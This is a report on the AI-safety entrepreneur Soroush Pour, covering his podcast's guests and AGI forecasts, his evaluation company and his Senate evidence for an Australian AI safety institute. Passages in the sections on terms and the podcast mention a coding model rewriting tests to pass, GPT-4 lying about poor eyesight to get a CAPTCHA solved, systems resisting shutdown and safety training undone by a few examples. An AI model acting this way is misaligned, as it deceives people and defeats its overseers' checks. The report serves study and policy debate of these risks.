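# Soroush Pour's podcast and public views on AI risk

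## Who Soroush Pour is and what the public record contains

Soroush Pour is a software engineer and technology entrepreneur who has worked mainly in San Francisco and Sydney. From November 2022 to June 2024 he hosted *The AGI Show*, an interview podcast on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities across most intellectual tasks. In 2023 he co-founded Harmony Intelligence, a company that began by testing advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and now sells security audits. In August 2024 he gave evidence on AI risk to an Australian Senate committee. He has made few public statements on the subject, nearly all as a podcast host, a witness or a chief executive. Each role had a different audience, which affects how much a statement reveals about his views.

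### Career

The months for each job come from Stackforce's *Soroush J. Pour*, a first-person profile in a directory of technology workers. The profile has at least one inconsistency, as its summary dates his exit from WealthLift, an early start-up, to 2011, while the job entry puts it in December 2013. A March 2025 press release from Harmony Intelligence is a second source for his two largest jobs, although Pour was its media contact. A trade-press report, Startup Daily's *US-Australian cybersecurity startup hacks $4.75 million Seed round* (2025), repeats the outline. The employers and job titles are therefore fairly secure, but the exact months rest on Pour's word.

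Pour earned a degree in mechanical engineering from Duke University, according to The Org's *Soroush J. Pour*, another directory profile. He went on to WealthLift, which taught beginners to invest, and a small software firm called Fireplace Labs. In April 2015 he joined Plaid, a company whose software connects apps to bank accounts. He stayed until August 2018, while the staff grew from about 15 to 170. After two years as an engineer, he became a manager and ran three teams, including Plaid's first dedicated cybersecurity team, for which he hired two senior security engineers. Harmony later relied heavily on this part of his career in its case to investors.

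Pour then left finance and spent a year on independent research into alternative proteins, which included work on three New Zealand farms. In February 2020 he joined Vow, a Sydney company that grows meat from animal cells, as its first engineer. By 2022 he was Head of Technology, with a group of about 35 engineers, scientists and manufacturing staff. He also invested in Ripe Robotics, a maker of fruit-picking robots, and joined its board in July 2021. Only the two directory profiles list the board seat, but Pour does have a connection to the company, since its chief executive, Hunter Jay, co-hosted the podcast's first interview.

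Pour explained why he turned to AI in an interview with *The Australian*, reprinted as Stockhead's *Australian AI hacking helper attracts big investors*. He said that six or seven years earlier, he had thought he could have the most impact in climate change and sustainability. He had followed AI since about 2014, and at some point concluded that it "was coming really fast and we're really not ready for it". From January to July 2023 he took what his profile calls a sabbatical in AI safety and alignment. He met people in the field, built small projects, recorded the podcast and completed ARENA, a machine-learning safety bootcamp in London. He had released the podcast's introductory episode two months before the sabbatical began, while still at Vow.

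Pour came to AI risk as an engineer and manager with long experience in security and brief formal training in alignment. His remarks on software testing and cyberattacks therefore carry more authority than his forecasts about AGI, a subject he had mostly been learning about from others.

Sources disagree on when Harmony began. Pour's profile gives July 2023. The Org's *Alex Browne* lists December 2023 as the start date for Browne, Pour's co-founder and a friend from Duke who had also worked at Fireplace Labs and Plaid. *Harmony Intelligence*, on the jobs site Built In Toronto, gives 2024 as the founding year. In *Third-Party Evals*, a talk published in October 2024, Pour (2024) called the company one year old, which fits the second half of 2023 better than any date in 2024. Browne may have joined some months after Pour started work.

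The main dates, from the start of the podcast to the latest confirmed news, are these:

- **13 November 2022:** Pour releases the introduction to *The AGI Show*. The first interview follows on 26 November.
- **July 2023:** Pour ends the sabbatical and, by his own dating, starts Harmony Intelligence.
- **19 June 2024:** The last two episodes of the podcast appear.
- **16 August 2024:** Pour gives evidence to the Senate committee in Canberra.
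- **March 2025:** Harmony announces US$3 million in seed funding for AI-based cyber defences.
- **Early 2026:** Pour's profile has him still chief executive, living in San Francisco and selling AI-assisted security audits.

The podcast dates come from the feed of the *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Show with Soroush Pour*, which in March 2026 still listed nothing after June 2024. The one later official mention of his company, Harmony, is on a page by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026*, which names it among the local contributors to an international review of AI safety research. The department updated that page on 1 June 2026, along with several older pages, so the date probably reflects routine maintenance and is weak evidence that Harmony did any new work that month.

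### The terms Pour and his guests use

On the show's page, Pour defines AGI as an artificial intelligence that "matches human level capabilities". The phrase doesn't specify which humans or which tasks. It could mean a system that equals an average office worker at a desk job, or one that equals specialists in every occupation, including physical work. People who agree about the pace of research can therefore give very different *timelines* (forecasts of when AGI or some other level of ability will arrive).

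*Alignment* is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. It is separate from ability. For example, a programming model that is rewarded whenever the tests pass may learn to rewrite the tests, which takes skill but is not what its developers intended. If such a system were powerful enough, people might no longer be able to correct it or switch it off, which is called *loss of control*.

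*Catastrophic risk* is broader and covers harm on the scale of a whole society, whether from a system that escapes control or a person who uses an obedient system to do damage. An August 2024 description of Harmony, attached to Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*, lists election manipulation, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and loss of control. Only loss of control is plainly a failure of alignment. In the other three, the system may be doing exactly what a human attacker asked, in which case better alignment to the user's wishes would not help.

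An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. In *red-teaming*, the tester acts as an adversary and tries to make the system fail, for instance by disguising a request that the developer has trained the model to refuse. Both usually concern *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

### An evaluation, worked through

In this invented example, a tester wants to know whether a model can break into a web application without human help. The tester sets up a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) with no internet access and installs a small online shop with one security flaw. The tester then puts a random string of characters in a file that only an intruder could read. The model gets a command line, the shop's address and two hours. A run succeeds only if the model reports the exact string. If the model succeeds in nine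 of twenty runs, it scores 45%. Harmony's own tests may look quite different.

The tester has to wipe the machine between runs. Otherwise, a password file left over from the fourth attempt could let the model succeed on the fifth, raising its score with no change in ability. Pour counted the need for this sort of cleanup among the main lessons of Harmony's first year, since much of the labour in evaluation is ordinary software engineering.

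He also wanted a comparison with people, a *human baseline*. The 45% means little alone. If hobbyists with a search engine can get into the same shop in an afternoon, the model adds almost nothing to the existing danger. But if only experienced professionals can do it, and need two days, a cheap program that succeeds nearly half the time in two hours is important news. Pour complained that many published evaluations fail here, because when a model triggers one, nobody changes their mind about the risk.

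A high score would show that the model can exploit this flaw in an undefended shop when told to. It would leave open whether the model could get through a company network with staff watching for intruders, and whether it would ever attack anything unprompted. A write-up of the same flaw may also have been in the model's training data, in which case the test measured recall.

A low score is harder to interpret, and this matters more for safety because low scores reassure people. If the model's true chance of success on each run is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability that it fails all twenty is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 14%. Twenty failures are therefore compatible with a model that succeeds one time in seven, and an attacker using such a model would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. More runs would narrow the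 range, but they would not help if the set-up were the problem, since a better prompt or an extra tool can turn failure into success with the same model.

Many developers do all this in-house, but outsiders have reason to doubt a low score from staff who have reasons to hope for one. A specialist firm may also have security skills that the developer lacks. The need for help is clearer for governments, because few of them employ many people who can build such tests. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources says that Australia's AI Safety Institute, the government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, works with outside technical experts. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), the department's account of a joint international test, names Harmony among five sources of Australian expertise. The test covered AI agents, which are systems that plan and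 carry out tasks with software tools. The department does not specify what Harmony contributed.

A weakness of outside testing is that testers usually need the developer's permission to access the model, and often its funding. Pour told the October 2024 audience that evaluations were still voluntary, which he called "a big issue", and argued for making them mandatory in some form so that laboratories would have a reason to prioritize them. A legal duty would also make it harder for a developer to drop a tester whose findings it disliked.

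### Podcast, parliament and company as evidence

The podcast is the longest part of the record, at fifteen episodes including the introduction, and the hardest to use. A host's choice of guests and questions is good evidence of what interests him but poor evidence of what he believes, since he can ask a guest when AGI will arrive without committing to a date himself. Naive questions are especially unreliable evidence of his views. In Soroush's post *[Linkpost] The AGI Show podcast*, which announced the show on a web forum, he described his intended listeners as technical people outside the field and promised to explain the jargon for them. When he asks a guest what alignment means, he may be asking on their behalf.

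Pour's views can be taken from the places where he speaks for himself, but not from his guests' opinions, even those he received warmly. In the sixth episode, he and Hunter Jay gave their own forecasts and disagreed. In the announcement, he says his purpose is to spread the ideas most likely to bring about "a safe & positive future for humanity with AGI". The episode notes sometimes include personal remarks, such as his praise for an introductory AGI safety course he had taken.

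Testimony to parliament is a more direct record of Pour's views, because a witness takes positions under his own name, but it is also advocacy. The Parliament of Australia lists the hearing of 16 August 2024 under an inquiry into the opportunities and impacts of AI for the country, and Pour fitted his public case to that theme. In a statement circulated after the hearing by the campaign group Australians for AI Safety, he warned that the outcomes could be catastrophic if government failed to act, and said that a national AI safety institute would help create "a powerful new export industry". He may well have believed both, but the export argument is the kind people make to politicians who want economic growth, so its prominence is weak evidence of how much it mattered to him.

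Attribution also needs care here because Pour testified in the same session as Greg Sadler, the campaign's spokesperson and chief executive of the charity Good Ancestors. The press statement puts Pour's words alongside Sadler's and a joint letter from more than forty experts. The two organisations gave separate opening statements, which Good Ancestors' *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI* lists one after the other, and only Harmony's is evidence of Pour's views.

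Descriptions of Harmony vary with the audience the company hopes to win. Built In Toronto, a site for job-seekers, gives its mission as ensuring "the safe flourishing of humanity" as AI advances. *Harmony Intelligence*, a listing in the CybersecTools directory for buyers of security products, describes code review with less noise and better-prioritised findings, and does not mention humanity's safety. The March 2025 release, aimed partly at investors, emphasises a wave of AI-powered attacks. These descriptions are compatible, but none reliably shows which concern comes first for the founder.

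They can also overstate. In the October 2024 talk, Pour counted one major government among Harmony's clients and partners; by March 2025, the company was described as a trusted evaluator for "leading AI labs and governments". Some of the difference may reflect real growth, since the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) credits Harmony with expertise for another joint test, published in February 2025. Government pages like this one can help confirm whether the company took part in a project, but they contain nothing about Pour's opinions.

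From the middle of 2023 Pour also had a commercial interest in the subject. When he told an audience that governments should require evaluations, he was running a company that sold them. That does not make the argument wrong, and it counts in his favour that he had left Vow, spent six months studying AI safety and recorded the first half of the podcast before he started the company. Those early episodes are the best evidence of what he believed before he had anything to sell.

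## The AGI Show: its aims, guests and forecasts

### Aims and size

Pour announced the show on the web forum LessWrong several months after the first episode. In his post, *The AGI Show podcast*, he said that he worked full-time on AGI alignment and that the show was part of that work. He wanted to "discuss and promote" ideas, so his guests included people he thought listeners should hear.

Pour's intended technical listeners had roughly the knowledge of someone with a technical undergraduate degree. Some would be new to AGI safety, and others would already want to contribute to it. The post is undated, but Pour mentions the fourth episode as finished and the second run of interviews as upcoming, so he wrote it between the end of March and the start of August 2023.

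Pour released fifteen episodes, numbered 0 to 14, with a total running time of about 18 hours. Episode 0, *What's the AGI Show?*, is a nine-minute introduction. Episodes 1 to 6 cover when AGI will arrive and last about six hours, while episodes 7 to 14 cover how people should respond and last about twelve. The show had still not resumed by May 2026, when Pour's page listed no new episodes.

The AGI Show's releases slowed before they stopped. In the second half of 2023, Pour usually released an interview within about five weeks of recording it. His conversation with the YouTube presenter Rob Miles, recorded that November, came out more than three months later, and one recorded in February 2024 took nearly four months. By then he was also running Harmony, which probably left him less time for the show. He did not announce in the feed that it was ending.

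### The first five interviews

The first guest was Logan Riggs Smith, an alignment researcher, whose episode came out four days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Pour pointed listeners to a report on AGI timelines by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, often called "Bioanchors", and to blogger Scott Alexander's commentary on it. Cotra estimates how much computing it would take to train a human-level system by comparing the task with biological processes, such as the computing a brain does over a lifetime. She then asks when that much computing will become affordable. Pour later built his own forecast around her estimates.

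The next three guests came to the question from different fields. Alex Browne, Pour's friend and later co-founder, was a machine-learning engineer who had worked with GPT-3 on commercial products. Jack Kendall was chief technology officer of Rain.AI, which made chips for neural networks, and his reading list covered causal reasoning and whether brains learn the way artificial networks do. Ryan Kupyn, a forecasting researcher at Amazon, had come first among more than 500 entrants in a 2022 prediction contest run by Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. The blog probably brought the show some listeners, since its *Links For April 2023* (2023) included an interview with Kupyn on forecasting AGI just after Pour released his.

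Kupyn mostly recommended books about error. He suggested *Animal Spirits*, by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, as a reminder that emotion can drive forecasts. He also chose Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* because it describes how people interact with complex systems in ways that defeat the designers' safety measures. The notes do not include his forecast date for AGI or those of the other guests.

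Browne returned for episode 5, in May 2023, because four months of progress had shortened his timeline. Pour's unusually detailed notes list the evidence. GPT-4, released that March, scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom 10%. It solved 31 of 41 easy problems from the programming site LeetCode, against 12 for GPT-3.5, but only 3 of 45 hard ones. Other papers in the notes showed how to get more from a model after training, by giving it an external memory, letting it use a calculator or run code, or telling it to check its own answers. If such additions work well, models can become more capable without getting larger, and a forecast based only on the cost of training will give a date that is too late.

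The list also included PaLM-E, a Google model for controlling robots. Knowledge from language had helped it with physical tasks, which have much less training data, and the notes call this transfer surprising. They also describe a safety test in which GPT-4 persuaded a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) by claiming to have poor eyesight. Pour was drawing listeners' attention to tests of dangerous behaviour before he had a company that sold them.

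### Pour's own forecasts

Pour recorded episode 6 with Hunter Jay on 18 June 2023 and released it a month later. Pour (2023) explained in *Will we see AGI this decade?* that they would combine what they had heard in the first five episodes with other data and give their own forecasts. He linked to a table of the predictions, which defines three milestones. AGI is an artificial system that can do most or all of the economically and politically useful tasks a human can do. Superintelligence significantly exceeds human ability at most or all of those tasks. An intelligence explosion is a dramatic rise in the world's total intelligence, by at least a hundredfold in less than ten years.

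Pour's dates were as follows:

| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 2043 | 2068 | 2068 |
| Superintelligence | 2053 | 2088 | 2180 |
| Intelligence explosion | 2063 | 2098 | never |

His answer to the question in the episode's title was close to no, since a 10% chance of AGI by 2043 means a lower chance before 2030.

The 90% date for AGI is almost certainly a slip. It repeats the 50% entry, including the explanation, and taken literally would mean that Pour's confidence rose from 50% to 90% within one year. He expected superintelligence to follow AGI by 10 to 30 years, with a longer gap if AGI came late. The gap is ten years in the first column and twenty in the second. A gap of thirty years in the third would put the intended AGI date around 2150, but that date is not in the table.

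Pour gave a short scenario for each date. In the fast one, Cotra's estimates of the computing needed turn out too high. Existing hardware is good enough with small improvements, and developers can train mostly on existing data and data that AI systems generate. AI matches people at cognitive work by 2033, although each hour of its work is expensive. Physical work and any other remaining tasks take another ten years.

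In the middle scenario, Cotra is right and the world needs better hardware, which takes about 25 years. Reinforcement learning and other data gathering take another ten years, followed by the same final decade for physical and remaining tasks. Counting from 2023, this comes to 2068.

The sum assumes that each stage starts only when the previous one ends. But robots can gather experience while chips improve, and engineers can work on physical tasks before AI has mastered every office job. If the stages overlapped completely, the same assumptions would give 2048, twenty years earlier. Pour gave no reason in the table for treating the stages as sequential.

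He expected an intelligence explosion within roughly ten years of superintelligence, unless a strong limit stopped further growth. He entered "never" in the last column, for the date by which an explosion would be at least 90% likely, because he put the chance that such explosions are impossible at 10% or more.

### The dispute with Jay

Pour says he and Jay disagreed about when AGI was likely to arrive, and argued over bottlenecks, hardware requirements and the need for sequential reinforcement learning. His notes don't include Jay's dates or arguments. The table shows part of Pour's own view. In its middle story, hardware accounts for 25 of the 45 years, and learning and data gathering account for ten.

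Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act and rewarding good results. Much of this can happen in parallel, since a thousand simulated robots can practise at once. The sequential part is harder to speed up, because some skills build on earlier ones and some actions take a long time to show their results. A system learning to manage a farm through a whole year would need a year to see the result of one attempt, unless the farm could be simulated. The case for a long delay is stronger if much of human work is like this.

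Pour's reading list for the episode included a much more sceptical forecast by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders. Their report, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, divides the path to AGI into ten steps, estimates the chance of each given that the earlier ones have succeeded, and multiplies the results to get 0.4%. They concede that multiplying ten probabilities nearly always gives a small number. Ten steps at 80% each, for example, come to about 11%. They argue that their steps are general enough to cover every plausible route, and that their estimates are properly conditional. Pour's figure for the same year was 10%, about twenty-five times theirs.

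One commenter on the forum version of the report disputed that learning time could delay AGI for so long. The commenter argued that people learn most physical skills from scratch within ten years and pick up a new one, such as driving, in tens of hours because they can draw on related experience, which AI systems should be able to do too. The objection applies equally to Pour's middle story, in which learning and then physical work take twenty years after the hardware is ready. His reading list included some evidence for the objection, a robot dog that learned to walk in an hour. This example weakens the case for a long delay but doesn't settle the question, because walking is a small part of physical work.

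### How the dates compare

Pour's 50% date was late by 2023 standards, though other serious forecasters gave even later ones. In January 2023, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) gave AGI a 10% chance by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2041. Its members' 50% dates had a standard deviation of nine years, so Pour's was three standard deviations later than their average. Part of the gap may come from definitions, because Pour also required AI to match people at physical work, but his middle scenario runs to 2058 even without its last decade.

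Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, came on the show in 2024 to discuss a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Pour (2024) said in *AI researchers expect AGI sooner w/ Katja Grace* that the researchers had "dramatically reduced their timelines" since earlier surveys. The combined forecast of the 1,714 who answered the main question gave a 25% chance by 2032, and a 50% chance by 2047, of AI that could do every task better than people.

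For the automation of all human jobs, however, the survey's 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than its date for tasks. This gap is hard to explain, because jobs consist of tasks. A commenter under *The case for AGI by 2030* suggested that the researchers had probably not thought the question through, or that they expected people to keep preferring humans in some jobs. Pour promised listeners an explanation of "why we can be confident in its results". The survey is good evidence that researchers' expectations had moved, but the gap between the two answers is a reason to treat any single date from it as rough.

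A group of superforecasters cited in the same discussion, people with strong records of predicting world events, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2081. The commenter put little weight on this forecast too, because the group had badly misjudged the growth of computing, knew little about AI, and had earned their records on short-term political questions. Pour's forecast fell between those of the AI researchers and the superforecasters.

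Forecasts have since moved much earlier. In February 2026, the community on Metaculus, a forecasting site, gave AGI a 50% chance by 2033. In Pour's fast story, AI matched people only at cognitive work by that year. In May, an average of several forecasting and betting sites compiled by Goodheart Labs gave AGI a 50% chance by 2031, with an 80% range of 2027 to 2043. That range puts the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 90%, compared with the 10% Pour gave three years earlier. The forecasters' definitions of AGI vary and some are less demanding than his, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

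In a later account of his career, Pour recalled concluding that AI "was coming really fast", which fits poorly with the even odds of AGI by 2068 in the 2023 table. He may have meant AI in general, or he may have shortened his timeline after June 2023. Either way, he was about to start an AI safety company when he thought AGI was probably more than forty years away, so his concern did not depend on AGI being close.

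### How to respond

The second run opened in August 2023 with Richard Dazeley, a professor at Deakin University in Melbourne who works on alignment. He discussed what AGI might look like, which technical and legal measures could make it safe, and the field's history of failed predictions. The episode notes correct the dates he gave for two of these, quoting Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast that machines would do any human work within twenty years and Marvin Minsky's 1970 forecast that a machine would match an average person within three to eight years. These failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but they are little evidence of whether a particular later forecast is wrong.

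Three episodes were largely about bringing people into the field, and served the listeners in Pour's post who wanted to put their skills to use. Jamie Bernardi of BlueDot Impact described its free courses on AI safety. Ryan Kidd, co-director of the research training programme MATS, explained who should apply, and Pour put the application deadline in the episode notes. Rob Miles, whose YouTube channel on AI safety had 145,000 subscribers, gave advice on education and advocacy. His videos explain ideas such as instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and protection from being switched off.

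Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a shared concern in the technical episodes. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. According to the notes to Kidd's episode, it could work for a while but is "unlikely forever as we scale". A rater can judge a short summary easily but may not notice a subtle flaw in a long proof or a large program, and a model trained on such ratings learns to produce work that looks right. Thomas Larsen, who had moved from technical research to the Center for AI Policy in Washington, surveyed the proposed remedies, including debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides so that a person can judge a question too hard to answer alone.

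Stephen Casper, an MIT doctoral student who had written a paper with Pour, discussed the limits of RLHF in the last and longest episode, which runs for two hours and 42 minutes. His reading list included a finding that as few as ten training examples can undo a model's safety training. This suggests that the training often leaves a dangerous ability in place and only teaches the model not to use it. Two responses are unlearning, which tries to remove the ability itself, and latent adversarial training. In ordinary adversarial training, developers look for prompts that make the model misbehave and train it to resist them, but the model may still be vulnerable to prompts they didn't find. In the latent version, they alter the model's internal activity until it misbehaves, then train it to behave well despite the change. They can then guard against some failures without knowing which prompts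 would cause them.

Adam Gleave's episode was closest to Harmony, the business Pour was building. Gleave ran FAR AI, a non-profit that does safety research too expensive for universities but not ready to sell, including an adversarial attack on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. His ideas for new projects included consumer reports on the safety of AI models. According to Pour's dates, Harmony was about three months old when they spoke, so it cannot have come from Gleave's idea.

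### The range of views

Nine of the thirteen guests worked on AI safety or studied AI's long-term future, including everyone in the second run. Several belonged to the same small network. Larsen had been through the programme Kidd helped run, Kidd's reading list recommended Bernardi's courses, and Gleave's list recommended ARENA, the bootcamp Pour had attended. A listener would have learned a good deal about these guests' disagreements over which research was most promising, but nearly all of them had built careers on the premise that advanced AI could be very dangerous.

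In Pour's notes, no guest argues that AGI is impossible or that fears about it are exaggerated. The notes are short, and some guests may have voiced doubts that he left out. Grace was the best placed to do so. An episode of another podcast, AXRP's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), had introduced her as someone who studied the weak points in arguments that AI could be catastrophic. Pour's notes on their conversation do not mention that work, but link to Joe Carlsmith's report on the risk from power-seeking AI and Nick Bostrom's paper on technologies that could destroy civilisation. The clearest doubt about timing came from Pour himself, who gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2068.

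The show had no prominent researcher who expected current methods to stall, and no critic who thought talk of catastrophe distracted from present harms such as biased decisions or surveillance. Such guests would have tested the premise most other guests shared and helped listeners new to the subject. But Pour had set out to promote ideas he thought important, and never promised a balanced debate.

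The show also covered deliberate misuse of AI much less than alignment. Kidd's reading list included a paper on whether language models could make dangerous biology more accessible, but no episode was mainly about biological weapons or cyberattacks. Pour later based his business on the danger of cyberattacks.

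## Evidence to the Australian Senate on AI risk and regulation

### The inquiry and the hearing

In March 2024, the Australian Senate set up the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence to study how the spread of AI would affect the country. The terms of reference, which open the Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), covered bias, threats to democracy, environmental impacts and ways to build a responsible local industry. They did not mention catastrophic risk, so witnesses who wanted to discuss it had to raise it under the general heading of risks and harms.

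Australia had already acknowledged the danger in November 2023 as one of 28 signatories to the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The Australian Senate's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, the final report's chapter on risk and law, says Good Ancestors took this as a commitment to develop ways of evaluating models and to support international safety research. Australians for AI Safety read the Seoul Declaration of May 2024 as a promise to "create or expand" AI safety institutes, while Australia's AI Safety Institute's *About us* describes a looser commitment to advance the science of AI safety. By August, Australia had not moved to create an institute, although the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore had.

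Pour and Greg Sadler appeared in Canberra on 16 August, on the same day as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Pour recommended an institute, as did Lee Hickin of Microsoft, who told the senators that Australia had an opportunity to join the growing network of such institutes. After hearing what Britain and Canada spent on theirs, Senator David Pocock, an independent, said it seemed "very doable".

Pour's published case consists of four sentences quoted in the Australians for AI Safety press release, just after it mentions his testimony. The release does not make clear whether he said them to the senators or supplied them separately. Either way, they show his public position, but they may be a compressed version of what he told the committee.

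### Pour's argument

Pour's first claim was that the next generation of AI models could pose grave risks to public safety. He gave no probability or date. Since he had expected AGI to be decades away, he was probably worried about systems well short of it.

The committee was ready to accept Pour's first claim. Its report defines frontier models as general-purpose systems with capabilities that could severely threaten public safety, such as designing chemical weapons or evading human control. The claim is therefore true of every frontier model by definition, which makes it uninformative. Someone would still have to find out whether a particular model had those capabilities. The press release also cited a University of Queensland finding that 80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority. This is good evidence of public worry, which matters to senators, but weak evidence that AI is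 dangerous.

Pour then said that the outcomes could be catastrophic if government failed to "take these risks off the table". He did not need to claim this much, and Australia could not eliminate those risks. The Kingston AI Group, a body of Australian AI professors, pointed out to the inquiry that most of the industry is overseas. Australia can set conditions on how people use AI within its borders, but it cannot stop an American or Chinese company from training a dangerous model.

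Government can make an attack harder to carry out. Good Ancestors proposed changing Australia's biosecurity import rules to require safety screening of synthetic DNA, which would obstruct someone trying to build a pathogen regardless of which AI model had helped them. Measures like this support a weaker version of Pour's second step, that government can reduce the risks without removing them.

Pour proposed urgently creating an AI safety institute. His published statement does not describe its duties, but Good Ancestors proposed that it evaluate advanced systems, drive research on frontier models and work with similar bodies abroad. Evaluation would help with the problem in Pour's first step, because it can show which models are dangerous. But someone would still have to act on the results. If the institute found that a model could plan a cyberattack, it would need either a cooperative developer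 or a law that let the government delay the model's release. Pour did not ask for such a law in his August statement, though his October call for mandatory evaluations came closer.

Finally, Pour argued that an institute would help create an export industry. The press release cited a forecast that the global AI assurance industry, companies that check whether AI is safe, could be worth US$276 billion by the end of the decade, but it did not estimate Australia's share. An institute might increase that share by training specialists and by giving local firms a government client that would impress foreign buyers. But it might reduce that share by hiring the few specialists those firms need or by offering their services for free.

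Pour's premise that Australians have world-leading skills has some support. Hickin said much the same, and the Australian Government (2026) later listed AI evaluation among the country's research strengths. But competitors in Britain and the United States already had institutes to work with, so skill alone would not have guaranteed exports.

The export argument also doesn't depend on the safety argument. A government could want the industry even if it thought catastrophe very unlikely, and if it took Pour's warning seriously, it should have been willing to fund testing even at a loss.

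### The commercial interest

Pour's company stood to gain from his proposal, since a new institute would have been a natural client. He also said that Australian businesses, which included his own, received far too little government support. The press release gave his title and described Harmony's services, so readers could see this interest, but it contains no reply from Pour about it. Neither the committee's chapter on regulation nor the dissent by the inquiry's Coalition senators mentions the interest.

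Sadler, who ran a charity, and Microsoft, whose own models the institute might test, both wanted the same institute, which is a reason not to dismiss the proposal as a sales pitch. However, a large developer like Microsoft may prefer an advisory body to binding rules. Pour's conflict of interest matters most for the export claim, because he was predicting growth in his own market and offered no independent estimate of what Australia would gain.

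### The joint written answers

The senators sent the two witnesses away with homework. Good Ancestors and Harmony replied together with five answers to questions on notice, all within two weeks of the hearing. The Australian Senate's *Additional Documents* lists them as follows:

| Subject | Senator who asked | Received |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace participation | Tony Sheldon (Labor, chair) | 29 August 2024 |
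| Regulating deepfakes | David Pocock (independent) | 29 August 2024 |
| Funding and structure of an AI safety institute | David Pocock | 29 August 2024 |
| Engaging government on AI safety policy that cuts across portfolios | David Shoebridge (Greens, deputy chair) | 29 August 2024 |
| Canadian and EU AI acts compared, as applied in Australia | David Shoebridge | 30 August 2024 |

Both organisations put their names to every answer, so the positions are joint. Only the question about the institute is clearly within Harmony's speciality. The committee was asking many witnesses about deepfakes and workplaces, and Good Ancestors, a policy charity, was better placed to compare statutes than Harmony, a testing company. The answers are therefore not a good guide to Pour's personal priorities.

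Shoebridge's legal question was hard to answer in August 2024 because only one of the two acts was law. The EU's act, in force since 1 August, bans some uses of AI (such as social scoring by governments), puts conditions on high-risk uses (such as ranking job applicants), and leaves most others largely unregulated. Canada's bill, still before its parliament, would have required "high-impact" systems to meet safety and human rights standards and created criminal offences for reckless use.

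Rules that sort AI by how risky it is are hard to apply to frontier models, a weakness that bears on Pour's warning. The same model can rank job applicants and look for software flaws, so its developer may not know which category it belongs in. Submissions to an earlier government consultation had made a similar objection, that a risk-based scheme could miss unpredictable dangers from general-purpose models.

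### The case against new rules

Several witnesses and submitters doubted that Australia needed an AI act. The broadcaster SBS argued that the country already had relevant laws and that new ones might duplicate them. The Governance Institute of Australia pointed to existing laws on corporations, privacy and consumer protection. The Financial Services Council did not want industry "unduly burdened with red tape" where sector rules already dealt with the risk. Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, took a middle position, favouring adapting existing laws first and then legislating for any remaining gaps.

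The two Coalition senators on the committee, McGrath and Reynolds, agreed with much of this. In *Dissenting report from Senator the Hon James McGrath*, they accepted an AI act only as a last resort, because they expected it to hold back private companies at a time when productivity was barely growing. They still called AI an unprecedented threat to Australians' cyber security and privacy, and described the government's inaction as "a disgrace".

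The dispute is largely about whether the law should act before or after harm occurs. Most existing law applies after a company has harmed someone, when the victim or a regulator takes it to court. This can work well for a biased hiring tool, where the harm is limited and compensation is meaningful, but it works badly for an engineered pathogen or an attack on the power grid, where compensation would come too late and the culprit may be beyond the reach of the courts. In January 2024, the government had conceded that existing laws did not adequately prevent harms from AI. Its later proposals paper added that many of those laws assume a human made the decision.

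Little of the opposing case applies to what Pour asked for in August, because an institute that tests models and publishes the results would not create paperwork for banks or broadcasters. The objection about red tape is stronger against the mandatory evaluations he supported in October, though the burden would depend on whether they were required only of the few companies that build frontier models or of everyone who uses them.

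### What the committee recommended

The committee reported in November 2024 and sided with those who wanted new law. The first of its thirteen recommendations was a dedicated act to regulate high-risk uses of AI across the economy. The third was to explicitly include general-purpose models in the list of high-risk uses, which partly addresses the problem that one system can have many uses. Its reasons included the developers' secrecy, market power and use of copyrighted work. The committee said elsewhere that preventing catastrophic uses of AI was "a key consideration", but it spent more of the chapter on its frustration with Amazon, Google and Meta.

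None of the thirteen recommendations called for a safety institute. The Australian Senate report's chapter on regulation mentions the idea in one sentence, which records support for an oversight body "such as an AI safety institute" that could evaluate models. The sentence has two notes, one citing Sadler's oral evidence and the other a group of submissions, including one from Australians for AI Safety. Neither note names Pour or Harmony. The short passage on catastrophic risk also relies on Good Ancestors for its account of what Australia promised at Bletchley.

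Pocock (2024), in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, went further than his colleagues and called on the government to fund a national AI safety centre in the next federal budget. He quoted Sadler, who had argued that the existing National AI Centre had a competing aim because it had to promote AI adoption. Pour may have influenced Pocock at the hearing or through the joint answer on funding, but Pocock did not quote him, and the argument is attributed to Sadler in the published documents.

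### The institute

The government announced an AI safety institute in November 2025, fifteen months after the hearing. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, ministers Ayres and Charlton said it would evaluate new AI capabilities, advise on changes to the law and work with similar bodies overseas. They did not credit the Senate inquiry. By then Australia had signed two international declarations, and several allies had run institutes for a year or more, so the government had other reasons to act.

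In its formal response to the inquiry on 1 April 2026, the Australian Government said that established laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI risks. The institute would receive A$29.8 million over four years and A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. It would monitor and test frontier models but would not be a regulator. Pour got the institute he had asked for, but on the wider question of new law the government largely sided with the submitters who had opposed an AI act.

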